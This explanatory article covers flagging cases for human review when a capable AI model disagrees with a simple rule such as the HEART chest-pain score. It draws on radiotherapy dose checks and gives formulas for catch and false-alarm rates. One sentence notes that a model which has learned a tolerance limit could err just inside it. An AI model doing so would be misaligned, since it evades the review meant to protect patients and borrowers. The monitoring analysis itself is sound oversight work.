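# Disagreement between a simple transparent rule and a capable model as a trigger for human review

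## What the trigger is and what it is meant to catch

An organisation that lets an AI model decide whom to admit to hospital, or whom to lend money to, cannot check every decision by hand, so it needs a way to choose the few that a person will review. One way is to run a simple rule alongside the model and call in a person whenever the two disagree. The rule, called the baseline, fits on a card, and anyone can work through it with a pencil. The AI system, called the capable model, is usually more accurate but much harder to interpret. The organisation uses the baseline only to pick cases for review.

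### A patient with a score of 3

A man of 58 comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Most such patients have nothing wrong with their hearts, but a minority are in real danger. Doctors in many countries sort them with the HEART score, which dates from 2008. The letters stand for history, electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item earns 0, 1 or 2 points. *Predictive Performance of the HEART Score for Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Martins, Amado and colleagues, 2026) gives the criteria, and the last column of the table applies them to this patient.

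| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | The man of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious | 1 |
| ECG | Normal | Nonspecific disturbance | Significant ST depression | 0 |
| Age | 45 or under | 45 to 65 | 65 or over | 1 |
| Risk factors | None known | One or two | Three or more, or known arterial disease | 1 |
| Troponin | Within the normal limit | One to three times the limit | Three times the limit or more | 0 |

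The total is 3, the highest score that counts as low risk, and low-risk patients usually go home. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports an elevated risk among patients with exactly this score at one American hospital. *Exponential Modeling and Confidence Interval Analysis Reveal Limited Precision* (Dobies, 2026) re-analyses published figures and estimates the chance of a major cardiac event within thirty days at 0.1% for a score of 0 and 2.6% for a score of 3 (confidence interval 0.4% to 4.8%). American cardiology guidelines call patients low risk only if that chance is below 1%.

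Suppose the hospital also runs a capable model. It might be a neural network that works from a series of ECG recordings, like the one in *Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction*. Its output for this man is admission, while the baseline's is discharge. Software compares the two outputs and finds a departure, meaning a case in which the model's output differs from the baseline's by more than a set tolerance. The size of the tolerance hardly matters here because the two outputs are opposites. The software then sends the case to a senior doctor, which makes it a flagged case. She sees both outputs and the five item scores, examines the patient and decides. The hospital records the outputs, her decision and her reason, and later what happened to him.

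If the patient would have been fine at home, the model was wrong and the flag caught an error. If he was going to have a heart attack, the model was right and the flag was a false alarm. It counts as a false alarm even though the patient was in danger, because the flag is meant to catch the model's errors and the model made none.

The log can be misleading on this point. Studies of the HEART score usually count a procedure to reopen a coronary artery as a cardiac event, and Dobies warns that such procedures depend on treatment decisions. Suppose the doctor sides with the model and admits the man. A cardiologist finds a narrowed artery and opens it, the log records an event, and the model appears to have been right. If the man had gone home, the same artery might have caused no trouble for months. So a hospital that wants to learn its false-alarm rate from its own records has to decide beforehand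 what counts as the model being right.

A disagreement trigger cannot catch a case that the rule and the model get wrong in the same way, because it sends a case for review only when the two differ. In *Time-stratified HEART score discrimination and calibration in emergency chest pain*, Eke Kurt, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 2,800 chest-pain patients at an Istanbul hospital. Among the 574 who arrived outside working hours and scored 3 or less, 13 had a heart attack or another major event within thirty days. If a capable model had also sent some of those 13 home, it would have agreed with the score, and the trigger would not have called anyone to review them.

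### AUC, calibration and base rate

The usual measure of how well a score or model sorts cases is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also known as the C-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who went on to have an event had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In Istanbul the HEART score reached a respectable 0.830 outside working hours and 0.821 within them. It did much worse in a Tanzanian cohort cited by Eke Kurt and colleagues, where ECG interpretation was limited and no high-sensitivity troponin test was available. The AUC there was 0.61, so a hospital in that setting would be checking its model against a rule only slightly better than chance.

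AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have an event. For the off-hours patients in Istanbul, probabilities from an earlier validation study implied about 376 events, but 305 occurred. The score ranked patients well, but the percentages attached to it were too high. If a trigger compares the two systems' percentages, a badly calibrated baseline will differ from a good model even on patients whom both rank alike.

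The base rate is how common something is in the whole group. Of the 2,800 Istanbul patients, 402 had events, a base rate of 14.4%. A good model has a low base rate of errors, so false alarms can outnumber caught errors even with a sensible trigger.

### A baseline of two questions

The HEART score depends partly on judgment, because someone has to decide how suspicious the history is, and people differ. Eke Kurt and colleagues cite a comparison of clinicians' scores with researchers' scores in which agreement on the history item was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). A second doctor who found the man's pain highly suspicious would have given him a score of 4, and the departure might not have occurred.

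Other baselines leave no such room. A fast-and-frugal tree is a sequence of questions, each with at least one answer that settles the case. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) gives the example of a loan decision. The lender first checks whether the applicant has been in her current job for more than five years, and refuses the loan if she hasn't. If she has, the lender checks whether she has ever defaulted, and lends only if she hasn't. Gadzinski and Castello want such trees as a readable starting point that they then improve with what neural networks find in the data, but a tree like this would also work well as a baseline.

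The tree would also fail in a characteristic way, because a good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. In the HEART score, a normal ECG can offset the points for age. The tree would reject an applicant three years into a job at the first question, even one with a spotless record and a large salary. If a lender's capable model approves good applicants of this kind, the trigger would repeatedly flag people who had recently changed jobs, though the reviewer would at least know why.

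### The case for it

The trigger's main advantage is that it provides a second opinion from outside the model. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* explains that the designers of the HEART score chose its items by expert opinion, without multivariate regression. If a hospital trained its model on records with badly coded diagnoses, for example, that flaw would not carry over to the score.

The baseline and the model are less independent than they look, though, because both may well use the same troponin blood test. The HEART score depends heavily on that test: in *The HEART score has less utility with high sensitivity troponin*, troponin alone achieved a C-statistic of 0.862, against 0.876 for the whole score. If the laboratory swaps two samples, the baseline and the model are likely to both be wrong. An organisation choosing a baseline should probably care as much about where its inputs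 come from as about how accurate it is.

The reviewer can also see how the rule reached its score. For the man of 58, history, age and risk factors contributed one point each, while the ECG and troponin contributed none. If the model's output is still admission, the ECG is an obvious place to look again. The baseline adds almost no cost because staff already collect the five items, but the reviewer's time does cost money.

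### The doubt, and Meehl's broken leg

The hospital adopted the model because it outperforms the score, so it is unclear why a disagreement between them should count against the model. The score was known to fail sometimes, and the disagreement may only be one of those failures.

In yes-or-no decisions, whenever the model departs from the baseline, one is right and the other is wrong. A model that is more accurate overall must therefore be right in more than half of those cases. Nobody installs a capable model expecting it to be less accurate than the baseline, and models do beat the HEART score. The review *Use of artificial intelligence in predicting in-hospital cardiac and respiratory arrest* describes a LASSO regression, a fairly simple statistical model that drops unneeded variables, which reached an AUC of 0.953 in chest-pain patients and significantly outperformed HEART and two other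 scores. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it predicted critical-care outcomes such as cardiac arrest, while HEART was built for a broader set of events.

The debate over simple formulas and richer judgement goes back at least to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl gathered between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. In all but one the formula did about as well or better, according to the passages reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Some of the formulas were very crude. For 1,000 parole cases in Illinois, a researcher named Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable, which gave an index similar to the HEART score. When the index predicted failure, it was right 69%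 of the time. Two prison psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, even after setting aside cases they considered doubtful, though they were slightly more accurate than the index when predicting success. In a later preface Meehl cited 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician.

Meehl's result was about people who combined facts in their heads and were, if anything, less accurate than the formula. A capable model combines facts by calculation, and it has normally beaten the baseline in a test before anyone relies on it. Meehl's result therefore doesn't justify being suspicious of a model just because it departs from the formula.

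Meehl also described the exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the formula. The broken leg is decisive, but the formula doesn't account for it because broken legs are too rare to have been included.

A capable model may have access to many such facts. The same review describes a model that predicted cardiac events with an AUC of 0.812 from systolic blood pressure and two measures of heart rate, none of which earns a point in the HEART score. But a departure from the rule looks the same from the outside whether or not there is a broken leg behind it, and people are prone to see one where there is none. In a study by Melton that Meehl discusses, counsellors forecast the first-year grades of university students. Those who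 already knew the formula's forecast tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the result was only borderline significant. Doctors who override the HEART score run the same risk.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language-model agent 60 difficult cases from a synthetic payments dataset. A conventional classifier had already scored them, and the agent could see that score and look up further evidence. The agent disagreed with the classifier eight times. Two of the disagreements corrected an error and six introduced one, each with a coherent written rationale. Eight cases are very few, and the classifier was itself fairly complex, so the study doesn't test disagreement with a simple rule. It does show that a system with more information and more steps can be less accurate than the one it disagrees with, and that a fluent explanation doesn't help a reader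 tell which is right.

A flag by itself is weak evidence that the model has erred. It prompts the reviewer to look for a fact outside the baseline that would justify departing from it. If she finds one, the model was probably right; if not, an error becomes more likely, though an opaque model may have picked up a real pattern that nobody can identify.

### When the rule decides first

A different design, easily mistaken for this one, also combines simple rules with a capable model. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) first run every case through a decision list, a short sequence of if-then rules. If a rule fits, its answer is final; otherwise the list abstains and an opaque model decides. In their mammogram example, one rule classifies a round mass with a well-defined margin as benign. Three such rules decide 63%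 of the test cases, and a neural network decides the rest. Across 13 datasets, the rules covered a median of 80.1% of cases, and the combined system was on average 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the opaque model alone.

That design never compares the two systems or involves a person. It is meant to give as many people as possible an explanation that actually determined their result. A hospital that used it as a safety check would leave the model unmonitored in exactly the cases that simple rules cannot settle. The disagreement trigger instead runs the simple rule on every case, including the hard ones, and the model's decision stands unless a person intervenes.

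Where short rules are as accurate as the opaque model, the two must be wrong equally often when they disagree, so a disagreement is as likely to be the model's mistake as the rule's. Where the model is much more accurate, a disagreement is far less likely to reveal a model error. The share of cases where short rules match the model's accuracy varies enormously. Frost and colleagues' rules covered 99.9% of cases in a set of criminal-justice records and 12.4% in a small set of heart patients.

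## Deciding when the model has departed from the rule

The 58-year-old man was an easy case because the model's output was admission and the baseline's was discharge. More often, both systems produce numbers, and the numbers almost never match exactly. The hospital therefore has to choose what to compare and how large a difference should trigger a review.

### Four measures of difference

Software can compare the two systems' decisions, risk bands, predicted probabilities, or ranks (where each system places the patient among all the hospital's chest-pain patients). For the same patient, some of these comparisons can show a disagreement while others don't. Suppose a hospital admits anyone whose chance of a major cardiac event within thirty days is 5% or more. It calls a chance below 5% low, 5% to 20% moderate, and anything higher high. It tolerates a gap of up to 10 percentage points in probability,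 or 20 places in a ranking from 1 to 100. In the table, the baseline's 2.6% for the 58-year-old man is Dobies's estimate for a HEART score of 3, and the other figures are invented.

| Patient | Baseline (rank) | Model (rank) | Decisions | Risk bands | Probability gap | Rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 58 | 2.6% (40) | 6% (50) | **Departure** | **Departure** | 3.4 points | 10 places |
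| Patient B | 18% (80) | 22% (84) | Both admit | **Departure** | 4 points | 4 places |
| Patient C | 22% (85) | 45% (93) | Both admit | Both high | **23 points: departure** | 8 places |
| Patient D | 1% (20) | 4% (45) | Both discharge | Both low | 3 points | **25 places: departure** |

Every patient in the table counts as a departure on at least one measure, and none does on all four. A hospital that reviewed patients who counted as departures on any of the four measures would review everyone in the table.

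Comparing decisions doesn't require percentages, so it works even when the rule gives only a points score. However, it counts 4.9% against 5.1% as a departure because they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, but not 22% against 45%, which fall on the same side. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) compares the underlying scores for this reason, since final labels can only be the same or different. Risk bands, which researchers have also used to compare predictions for patients with heart pumps, add more cut-offs and so more trivial departures like patient B's.

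The difference between the rule's and the model's predicted probabilities can be measured without dividing the scale at a cut-off, but calibration errors in either one can distort it. A difference of three percentage points also counts the same anywhere on the scale, although going from 1% to 4% quadruples a patient's risk and going from 50% to 53% hardly changes it. One remedy for the second problem is to compare log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. On that scale, the step from 1% to 4% measures 1.42 and the step from 50% to 53% only 0.12.

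Using ranks avoids the calibration problem, but a patient's rank depends on who else came to the hospital. Where many patients have similar risks, a small difference in risk can change a patient's rank a lot. The HEART score also has only eleven possible totals, so large groups of patients tie.

Comparing the rule's decision with the model's is the sensible starting point for a trigger meant to catch wrong decisions. The gap between their probabilities is worth adding as a second test where the probability itself has consequences, for instance if it determines a borrower's interest rate or how closely nurses watch a patient.

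### Lenient and severe departures

The table shows the size of each gap but not its direction, which matters a great deal. In a lenient departure, the model clears a patient whom the rule would hold back, and if the model is wrong, the patient may have a heart attack at home. In a severe departure, the model holds back a patient whom the rule would clear, and if the model is wrong, the patient spends a night in hospital unnecessarily and takes up a bed.

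The hospital can set a separate tolerance for each direction of disagreement. The software flags a case if the model's probability is below the baseline's by more than the lenient tolerance, or above it by more than the severe tolerance. With a lenient tolerance of 2 points and a severe tolerance of 15, a patient at 8% on the baseline and 5% on the model gets a review, while one at 8% and 20% does not. A single tolerance of 10 points would reverse both results.

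Wei and colleagues suggest that a symmetric measure may be preferable because it favours neither system. That suits a general comparison of two models, but a trigger exists to prevent harm, and the harms from errors in each direction are rarely equal and may fall on different people. A lender loses money when its model wrongly approves someone, but the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful rejection. If the lender sets tolerances by its own losses alone, it will review many cases where the model is more lenient than the rule and few where it is stricter. A wide tolerance in either direction also leaves room for a model that has learned the limit to err just inside it.

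### When a comparison means anything

The rule and the model have to predict the same outcome. In the chest-pain example, the neural network predicts hospital admission, while the HEART score predicts cardiac events. A man whose chest pain comes from pneumonia may need to be admitted even though his heart is healthy. Both outputs would then be right, and the flag would give the doctor no useful information. The same problem arises in lending. The mortgage records that Wei and colleagues use show whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. A model trained on them learns to predict lenders' decisions, so its disagreement with a scorecard for default could reflect past lending policy. Wei and colleagues avoid this by comparing two models of approval.

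The rule also has to apply to the case. A nurse could fill in the five HEART items for a patient with a broken wrist, but the total would be meaningless. Some activities, such as driving, have no short rule that covers the whole task. Wei and colleagues note that "stop or turn" still works when there is an obstacle ahead. A baseline like this covers only some situations, so the organisation needs another way to choose which of the remaining cases to review.

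Missing inputs can distort the comparison or prevent it. If the laboratory has not returned the troponin result and the software counts it as 0 points, the score may be up to two points too low, and the model's risk estimate will look too high. If the software skips the comparison instead, the patient gets no check. It is safer to label such cases "not comparable", count them, and decide in advance how many a person should see. Wei and colleagues treat abstaining models similarly, assigning each abstention a fixed deviation below the maximum so that it counts as neither agreement nor the worst possible disagreement.

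Language models often produce prose, which must be converted into the rule's categories before the two can be compared. The rule has two or three categories, and a recommendation such as "probably fine to go home, but repeat the troponin first" fits none of them neatly. The organisation can require the model to choose a category before it writes anything else, or use separate software to sort the text afterwards. If the software classifies that recommendation as a discharge and the rule also favours discharge, a departure from the rule may be hidden. Staff should therefore check a sample of the conversions by hand, keep the original text in the log, and treat conditional or unclear answers as cases for review.

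### Looking for the worst departure in advance

A trigger reacts to departures as they occur. Wei and colleagues look for the largest one before anybody relies on the model. Their method needs four things: the model *f*, a trusted reference model *f*₀, a measure of deviation *D*, and a set *C* of inputs to search. It then solves

max *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)) over all *x* in *C*.

The result is the largest difference between the two models, along with the input that produces it. The reference can be an established credit or medical score, a model that experts have inspected, or a system with a long record of use. The set *C* should include improbable but possible inputs, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Wei and colleagues build it by drawing a region around each real case. The search covers only the real cases if the regions have no width, and widening them adds combinations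 that nobody has recorded.

The difficulty of the search depends on the models. A decision tree divides all possible inputs into boxes and gives one output per box. To compare two trees, a program lists the pairs of boxes that overlap and picks the pair whose outputs differ most. Trees with 8 and 20 boxes have at most 160 such pairs. An additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input, is also manageable, because the program can find each input's largest and smallest contributions separately within each box of the reference tree.

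The comparison is much harder when the model is a large collection of trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that even deciding whether one tree always matches such a collection is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently as the problem grows. Wei and colleagues settle for upper and lower bounds in this case, and stop the search after two hours. For neural networks, they offer only a generic search by trial queries.

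In their mortgage example, the reference is a tree with eight boxes and an AUC of 0.750 on American mortgage applications from 2018. The model is additive and has an AUC close to 0.80. The largest lenient departure the search found involves applicants whose debt payments exceed 52% of their income. The tree gives them a low chance of approval, but the model puts a lot of weight on their request for preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction.

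The largest severe departure that Wei and colleagues describe goes the other way. The tree gives a group of applicants the same 65% chance of approval. Within that group, the model predicts a far lower chance for people who earn at most $28,500, have debt payments at 52% of income, and want to borrow slightly more than a $120,000 home is worth. An expert might well decide that the model is right and the tree too coarse. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger.

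An organisation could use such a search to repair a baseline before the trigger produces predictable false alarms, for example by splitting the tree's coarse group in two. The search cannot estimate the review workload, because it ignores how often each input occurs. It may also return a combination that could never exist. Its result depends entirely on the reference, and Wei and colleagues warn that someone could choose a reference that hides a model's faults.

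Later work has mostly tried to describe whole regions of disagreement instead of a single worst point. The reason, which Nair, Mattetti and colleagues already give in *What Changed?*, is that a retrained model can change its outputs for some groups while its overall accuracy stays the same. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) labels each case by whether two models agree, trains a decision tree on those labels, and turns the branches that end in disagreement into readable rules. Haldar, Saha and colleagues object in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that such a tree does not show where in the models' logic the difference arises. They approximate both models with a pair of trees that share their upper branches and split where the models diverge. For two models of breast cancer data, one rule picks out cases with one measurement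 between 116.05 and 118.85 and another below 0.1.

These rules are approximations from sample data. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the difference between two neural networks by tracking that difference layer by layer. This greatly speeds up proofs that the networks' numerical outputs stay within a set distance of each other, but it doesn't help prove that they always choose the same class. The choice of measure therefore affects which guarantees are possible as well as which cases get flagged. The method also requires both networks to have the same number of layers, so it suits comparing a network with its trimmed-down copy but offers little to a hospital that wants to compare a network with a points score.

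### Radiotherapy's second calculation

Radiotherapy departments have long experience with tolerances for disagreement between two calculations. A planning system calculates how much radiation a treatment machine must deliver, and a second calculation checks the result before treatment. *Verification of monitor unit calculations for non-IMRT clinical radiotherapy* (Stern, Heaton and colleagues, 2011), a report for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), describes how a second person once repeated the calculation by hand from look-up tables. Modern planning systems use detailed scans and complex algorithms, while the check often uses a simpler model of the body. The two results can no longer match exactly, so physicists need a limit beyond which they investigate.

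In *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system*, Haslam, Bonta and colleagues (2003) show how one clinic set such a limit. At the University of Chicago, they compared the planning system's dose with a second program's for 507 treatments of 303 patients, expressing each difference as a percentage of the planning system's dose. The second program's dose was higher by 1.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2% and a range from −3.3% to 6.1%.

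The average gap arises because the second program treats the patient's surface as flat and at right angles to each beam. Real bodies curve away, so the program overestimates the tissue around the beam and the radiation that this tissue scatters towards the target. Since this happens in nearly every plan, it doesn't indicate whether a particular plan is wrong. Haslam and colleagues therefore set their limits 3% either side of the average, so a plan needs checking if the difference is below −1.6% or above 4.4%. They estimated that about 1.2% of plans would fall outside these limits. If the differences follow a bell curve, limits of 3% either side of zero would have flagged about 9%, nearly all because of the flat-surface assumption.

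The same correction would not suit every patient. The average difference was 1.6% for prostate treatments and 0.2% for the female pelvis. With limits centred on 1.4%, a pelvic plan would trigger a check if its difference fell 1.8 points below the pelvic average or rose 4.2 points above it. Haslam and colleagues considered a separate correction for each part of the body but wanted more data first, because they had only 22 pelvic plans. A hospital or lender would face the same problem if its baseline ran high for one group of people.

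Haslam and colleagues advise physicists to check first whether the comparison point lies where the dose changes steeply, since a tiny shift in position can then produce a large difference. Physicists should then check the tissue depths. In one example, a planner accidentally includes the scanner table in the outline of a pelvic patient, which adds about 10 cm of supposed tissue to the path of some beams. With the correct depths, the second program would give a dose 20% higher than the plan. A physical test on a phantom, a block that stands in for the patient, would miss this mistake because the phantom has its own outline.

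The Chicago limits came from how closely the two programs usually agreed, and Haslam and colleagues did not test them on plans with known errors. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation* (Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test at a hospital in Würzburg, using 30 head-and-neck plans and 30 altered versions with faults such as a wrong beam energy, incorrect tissue densities or a flawed model of the beam. Each fault changed at least one important dose by 2% or more.

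Two measures were tried on the same recalculated doses, the largest difference in dose to the tumour region and gamma analysis. Gamma analysis compares two dose maps point by point and accepts a point if the other map has a similar dose nearby, here with tolerances of 2% in dose and 2 mm in distance. Doses were also measured physically with a phantom.

| Check | Altered plans caught, of 30 | Sound plans flagged, of 30 |
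|---|---|---|
| Second program, largest target-dose difference | 26 | 9 |
| Second program, gamma analysis | 14 | 1 |
| Phantom measurement, gamma analysis | 23 | 9 |

The target-dose measure had a catch rate (sensitivity) of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Gamma analysis caught 47% and raised almost no false alarms. Wegener and colleagues chose each limit to suit these same 60 plans, which makes both measures look better than they would on new plans. On seven new altered plans, the target-dose measure missed one and gamma analysis missed five. One plan with a wrong beam model passed gamma analysis comfortably, with 94.3% of points accepted, although the target dose was off by 3% and the dose to a salivary gland by 16.3%. The two dose calculations disagreed by one measure and agreed by the other, as with the patients in the chest-pain table.

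*A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* (Pulliam, Followill and colleagues, 2014) found even less overlap in routine work, though its checks were physical measurements, not recalculations. At a cancer centre in Houston, 301 of 13,003 plans had a measured dose at a single point more than 3% away from the calculated value, 95 failed gamma analysis, and only five failed both.

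The follow-up was lenient. Most of the 301 plans passed when staff measured again, usually at another point, and staff redesigned only three. All 95 that failed gamma analysis went ahead unchanged. When a result was barely outside the limit, such as 3.1%, staff often remeasured immediately and recorded only the passing value, so the published failure rate is somewhat too low. The response also depended on whether the measurement was above or below the plan. Treatments near the spine tended to measure lower than planned, and doctors generally accepted even large gaps because too much radiation can injure the spine.

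### Professional limits, and where the parallel is weak

An older AAPM recommendation, cited by Haslam and colleagues, was to resolve any difference above 5% before treatment. The most common limit for intensity-modulated treatments was also 5%, used by 51% of respondents in a 2012 AAPM survey included in the published file of *Electronic charting of radiation therapy planning and treatment* (Mechalakos, Dieterich and colleagues, 2021). The current guidance is *Independent Dose and MU Verification for IMRT Patient Specific Quality Assurance*, a 2021 AAPM report by Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues. *Towards implementation of independent calculation-based dose verification in proton therapy* (Chatchumnan, Vimolnoch and colleagues, 2025) summarises its suggested limits for a whole plan as 3% in uniform tissue and 5% in mixed tissue. For gamma analysis, physicists should act if fewer than 88% to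 90% of points pass at 3% and 2 mm. The guidance covers photon treatments, and Chatchumnan and colleagues found no specific criteria for protons.

They therefore calculated limits from 50 of their own plans in Bangkok. Their formula for the action limit adds the variance of the pass rates to the squared distance between the average and 100%, then multiplies the square root of that sum by six. The lowest acceptable pass rate is 100 minus half the result. With an average of 95.9% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points, it comes to about 85%. It was 82.0% for chest plans, where the two programs agreed less well, and 90.9% for pelvis plans. The worse the two calculations normally agree, the more disagreement the clinic accepts, which keeps the workload manageable but means larger errors can pass. A local limit should also be tested against known errors, as in Würzburg.

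Physicists have not agreed on where to set the limit. AAPM's *Tolerance Limits and Methodologies for IMRT Measurement-Based Verification QA* (2018) describes the limits for physical measurements as poorly defined and inconsistent across centres.

The second program is independent of the planning system, but it isn't always simple. The Chicago program used a cruder calculation, much like a baseline beside a capable model. The Würzburg program used the Monte Carlo method, which simulates the paths of huge numbers of particles. *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in Beijing of another Monte Carlo program, which matched physical measurements better than the planning system did. When the checking program is more accurate than the planning system, a disagreement is much stronger evidence of an error than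 a departure from the HEART score would be.

Even with that advantage, false alarms were common. Of the 207 plans Xu and colleagues studied, 14 failed a physical measurement. Their limit flagged all 14, but also 54 plans that passed. In a one-month trial with 110 new plans, it flagged 33, one of which was a real failure. Staff fixed that plan by slowing the metal leaves that shape the beam.

They could show that the other 32 were sound because a phantom measurement takes minutes and gives a physical result before treatment begins. A doctor reviewing the 58-year-old man has no such test and may have to wait thirty days to learn which system was right.

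## How many errors the trigger catches and how many false alarms it raises

Once a hospital has a year of patients' outcomes, it can count how often the model was wrong, how often the baseline was wrong, and how often both were wrong about the same patient. For yes-or-no decisions, those three counts determine how many of the model's errors the trigger catches and how many false alarms it raises.

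### The formulas for yes-or-no decisions

Let *m* be the share of all cases that the model gets wrong, *b* the share that the baseline gets wrong, and *c* the share that both get wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so shared errors raise no flag. The trigger flags only the cases where exactly one system is wrong, which is the model in *m* − *c* of all cases and the baseline in *b* − *c*. It therefore catches (*m* − *c*)/*m* of the model's errors, and (*b* − *c*)/(*m* + *b* − 2*c*) of its flags are false alarms.

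| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Departures, as a share of all cases | *m* + *b* − 2*c* |
| Yield, the share of flagged cases in which the model was wrong | (*m* − *c*) / (*m* + *b* − 2*c*) |
| Catch rate *r*, the share of the model's errors that raise a flag | (*m* − *c*) / *m* = 1 − *c*/*m* |
| False-alarm rate *f*, the share of the model's correct decisions that raise a flag | (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *m*) |

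The share of departures and the share *c* have older names, "disagreement" and "double fault" respectively. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* lists both among ten measures of how differently classifiers behave.

The trigger has to do better than random selection. If the hospital chose cases for review at random, it would review the same share of the model's errors as of its correct decisions, so *r* would equal *f* and the yield would equal *m*. The trigger's yield is *rm* / (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*)), which exceeds *m* only if *r* exceeds *f*. For a model that is right more than half the time, this requires the shared errors, *c*, to be below *m*(1 − *m* − *b*) / (1 − 2*m*).

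Independent errors are a useful benchmark. If the baseline is equally likely to fail whether the model is right or wrong, then *c* = *mb*, and the formulas reduce to *r* = 1 − *b* and *f* = *b*. A baseline that is right in 80% of cases would then catch 80% of the model's errors and flag 20% of its correct decisions.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, split the same requirement into two conditions. A check must agree with the model where the model is right and disagree where it is wrong. Their checks are themselves trained models, which usually meet the first condition because they learned from the same examples. The second is harder to meet because a similar model tends to repeat the mistake. A short hand-written rule has trouble meeting the first condition, even if it meets the second, because it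 is often wrong.

### A thousand patients, and then a better model

Suppose the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the baseline makes 200, and both are wrong in 30 of those cases. The table shows the errors caught and the false alarms for this example and three variations.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model errors | Shared errors | Flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | *r* | *f* | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
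| Original model | 50 | 30 | 190 | 20 | 170 | 40% | 17.9% | 10.5% |
| Original model, independent errors | 50 | 10 | 230 | 40 | 190 | 80% | 20% | 17.4% |
| Improved model | 10 | 8 | 194 | 2 | 192 | 20% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| Improved model, independent errors | 10 | 2 | 206 | 8 | 198 | 80% | 20% | 3.9% |

With the original model, doctors review 190 patients and find 20 errors, while 30 errors go through without review. Reviewing the same number of patients at random would find nine or ten errors, so the trigger finds roughly twice as many. That advantage depends on how many errors the rule and the model share. If they shared 42 errors instead of 30, random review would do slightly better than the trigger.

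The hospital then installs a better model that makes only 10 errors, 8 of which the rule also makes, and leaves the rule unchanged. The workload barely changes, because nearly all the flags come from the rule's own mistakes. But reviewers now catch only 2 of the model's errors in 194 reviews, about the same as the 1.94 they would catch on average by reviewing 194 randomly chosen cases.

The yield was bound to fall. As long as the model is more accurate than the baseline, the yield can't exceed *m* / (*m* + *b*), even with no shared errors. That limit is 20% for the original model and 4.8% for the improved one. The catch rate halved only because the example assumes that shared errors rise from 60% to 80% of the model's errors. Some rise is to be expected, because a better model probably first removes the errors that the available facts could have prevented. The remaining errors are then on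 patients whose facts are misleading for both the rule and the model. But the rise is still an assumption, and with independent errors the catch rate would have been 80% for both models.

A disagreement trigger becomes less useful as the model improves, unless the simple rule improves too. Even if only 1% of flagged cases are model errors, review may still be worthwhile if each of those errors is a missed heart attack and the reviewer recognises it. The hospital should then have a reason for using the trigger instead of choosing cases at random.

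The exception is a rule that contains information or a constraint the model lacks. Suppose the model produces its output when the patient arrives, and the software recalculates the HEART score after a second troponin test. Some of the model's remaining errors will be patients whose troponin rose between the two, and improving the model would not remove the score's advantage on those patients. Or suppose a lender may not lawfully lend above a certain multiple of income, and the model doesn't include that limit. A rule that checks only this limit catches every breach, and it raises few false alarms because it doesn't flag any other loans. In the formulas, new information keeps *c* small, and a narrow constraint keeps *b* small as well.

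A hospital can't tell from the number of departures alone which row of the table it is in. The original model departs from the rule in 19% of cases, but so would a model with 10 errors beside a rule with 184, if 2 of those errors were shared. The catch rate would be 40% for the original model and 80% for the other. The number of departures gives only one equation for three unknowns, which are the model's errors, the rule's errors and the errors they share. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) also has too few equations for its 13 classifiers, which have 8,191 separate and joint error rates between them, and handles this by assuming that the classifiers err independently. That assumption doesn't suit a trigger, because the hospital needs to find out how often the model and the rule err together.

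The hospital instead needs the true outcomes of a random sample of unflagged cases. A sample of 200 would contain about seven errors with the original model and about two with the improved one, so the estimate of missed errors is least reliable for the most accurate models.

### When the outputs are probabilities

The formulas still apply when both systems produce percentages and the hospital applies a cut-off to each. They need to be restated if the hospital instead flags cases by the gap between the two percentages, because a single probability is seldom clearly right or wrong. If a patient with a predicted risk of 3% has a heart attack, that doesn't show the prediction was bad.

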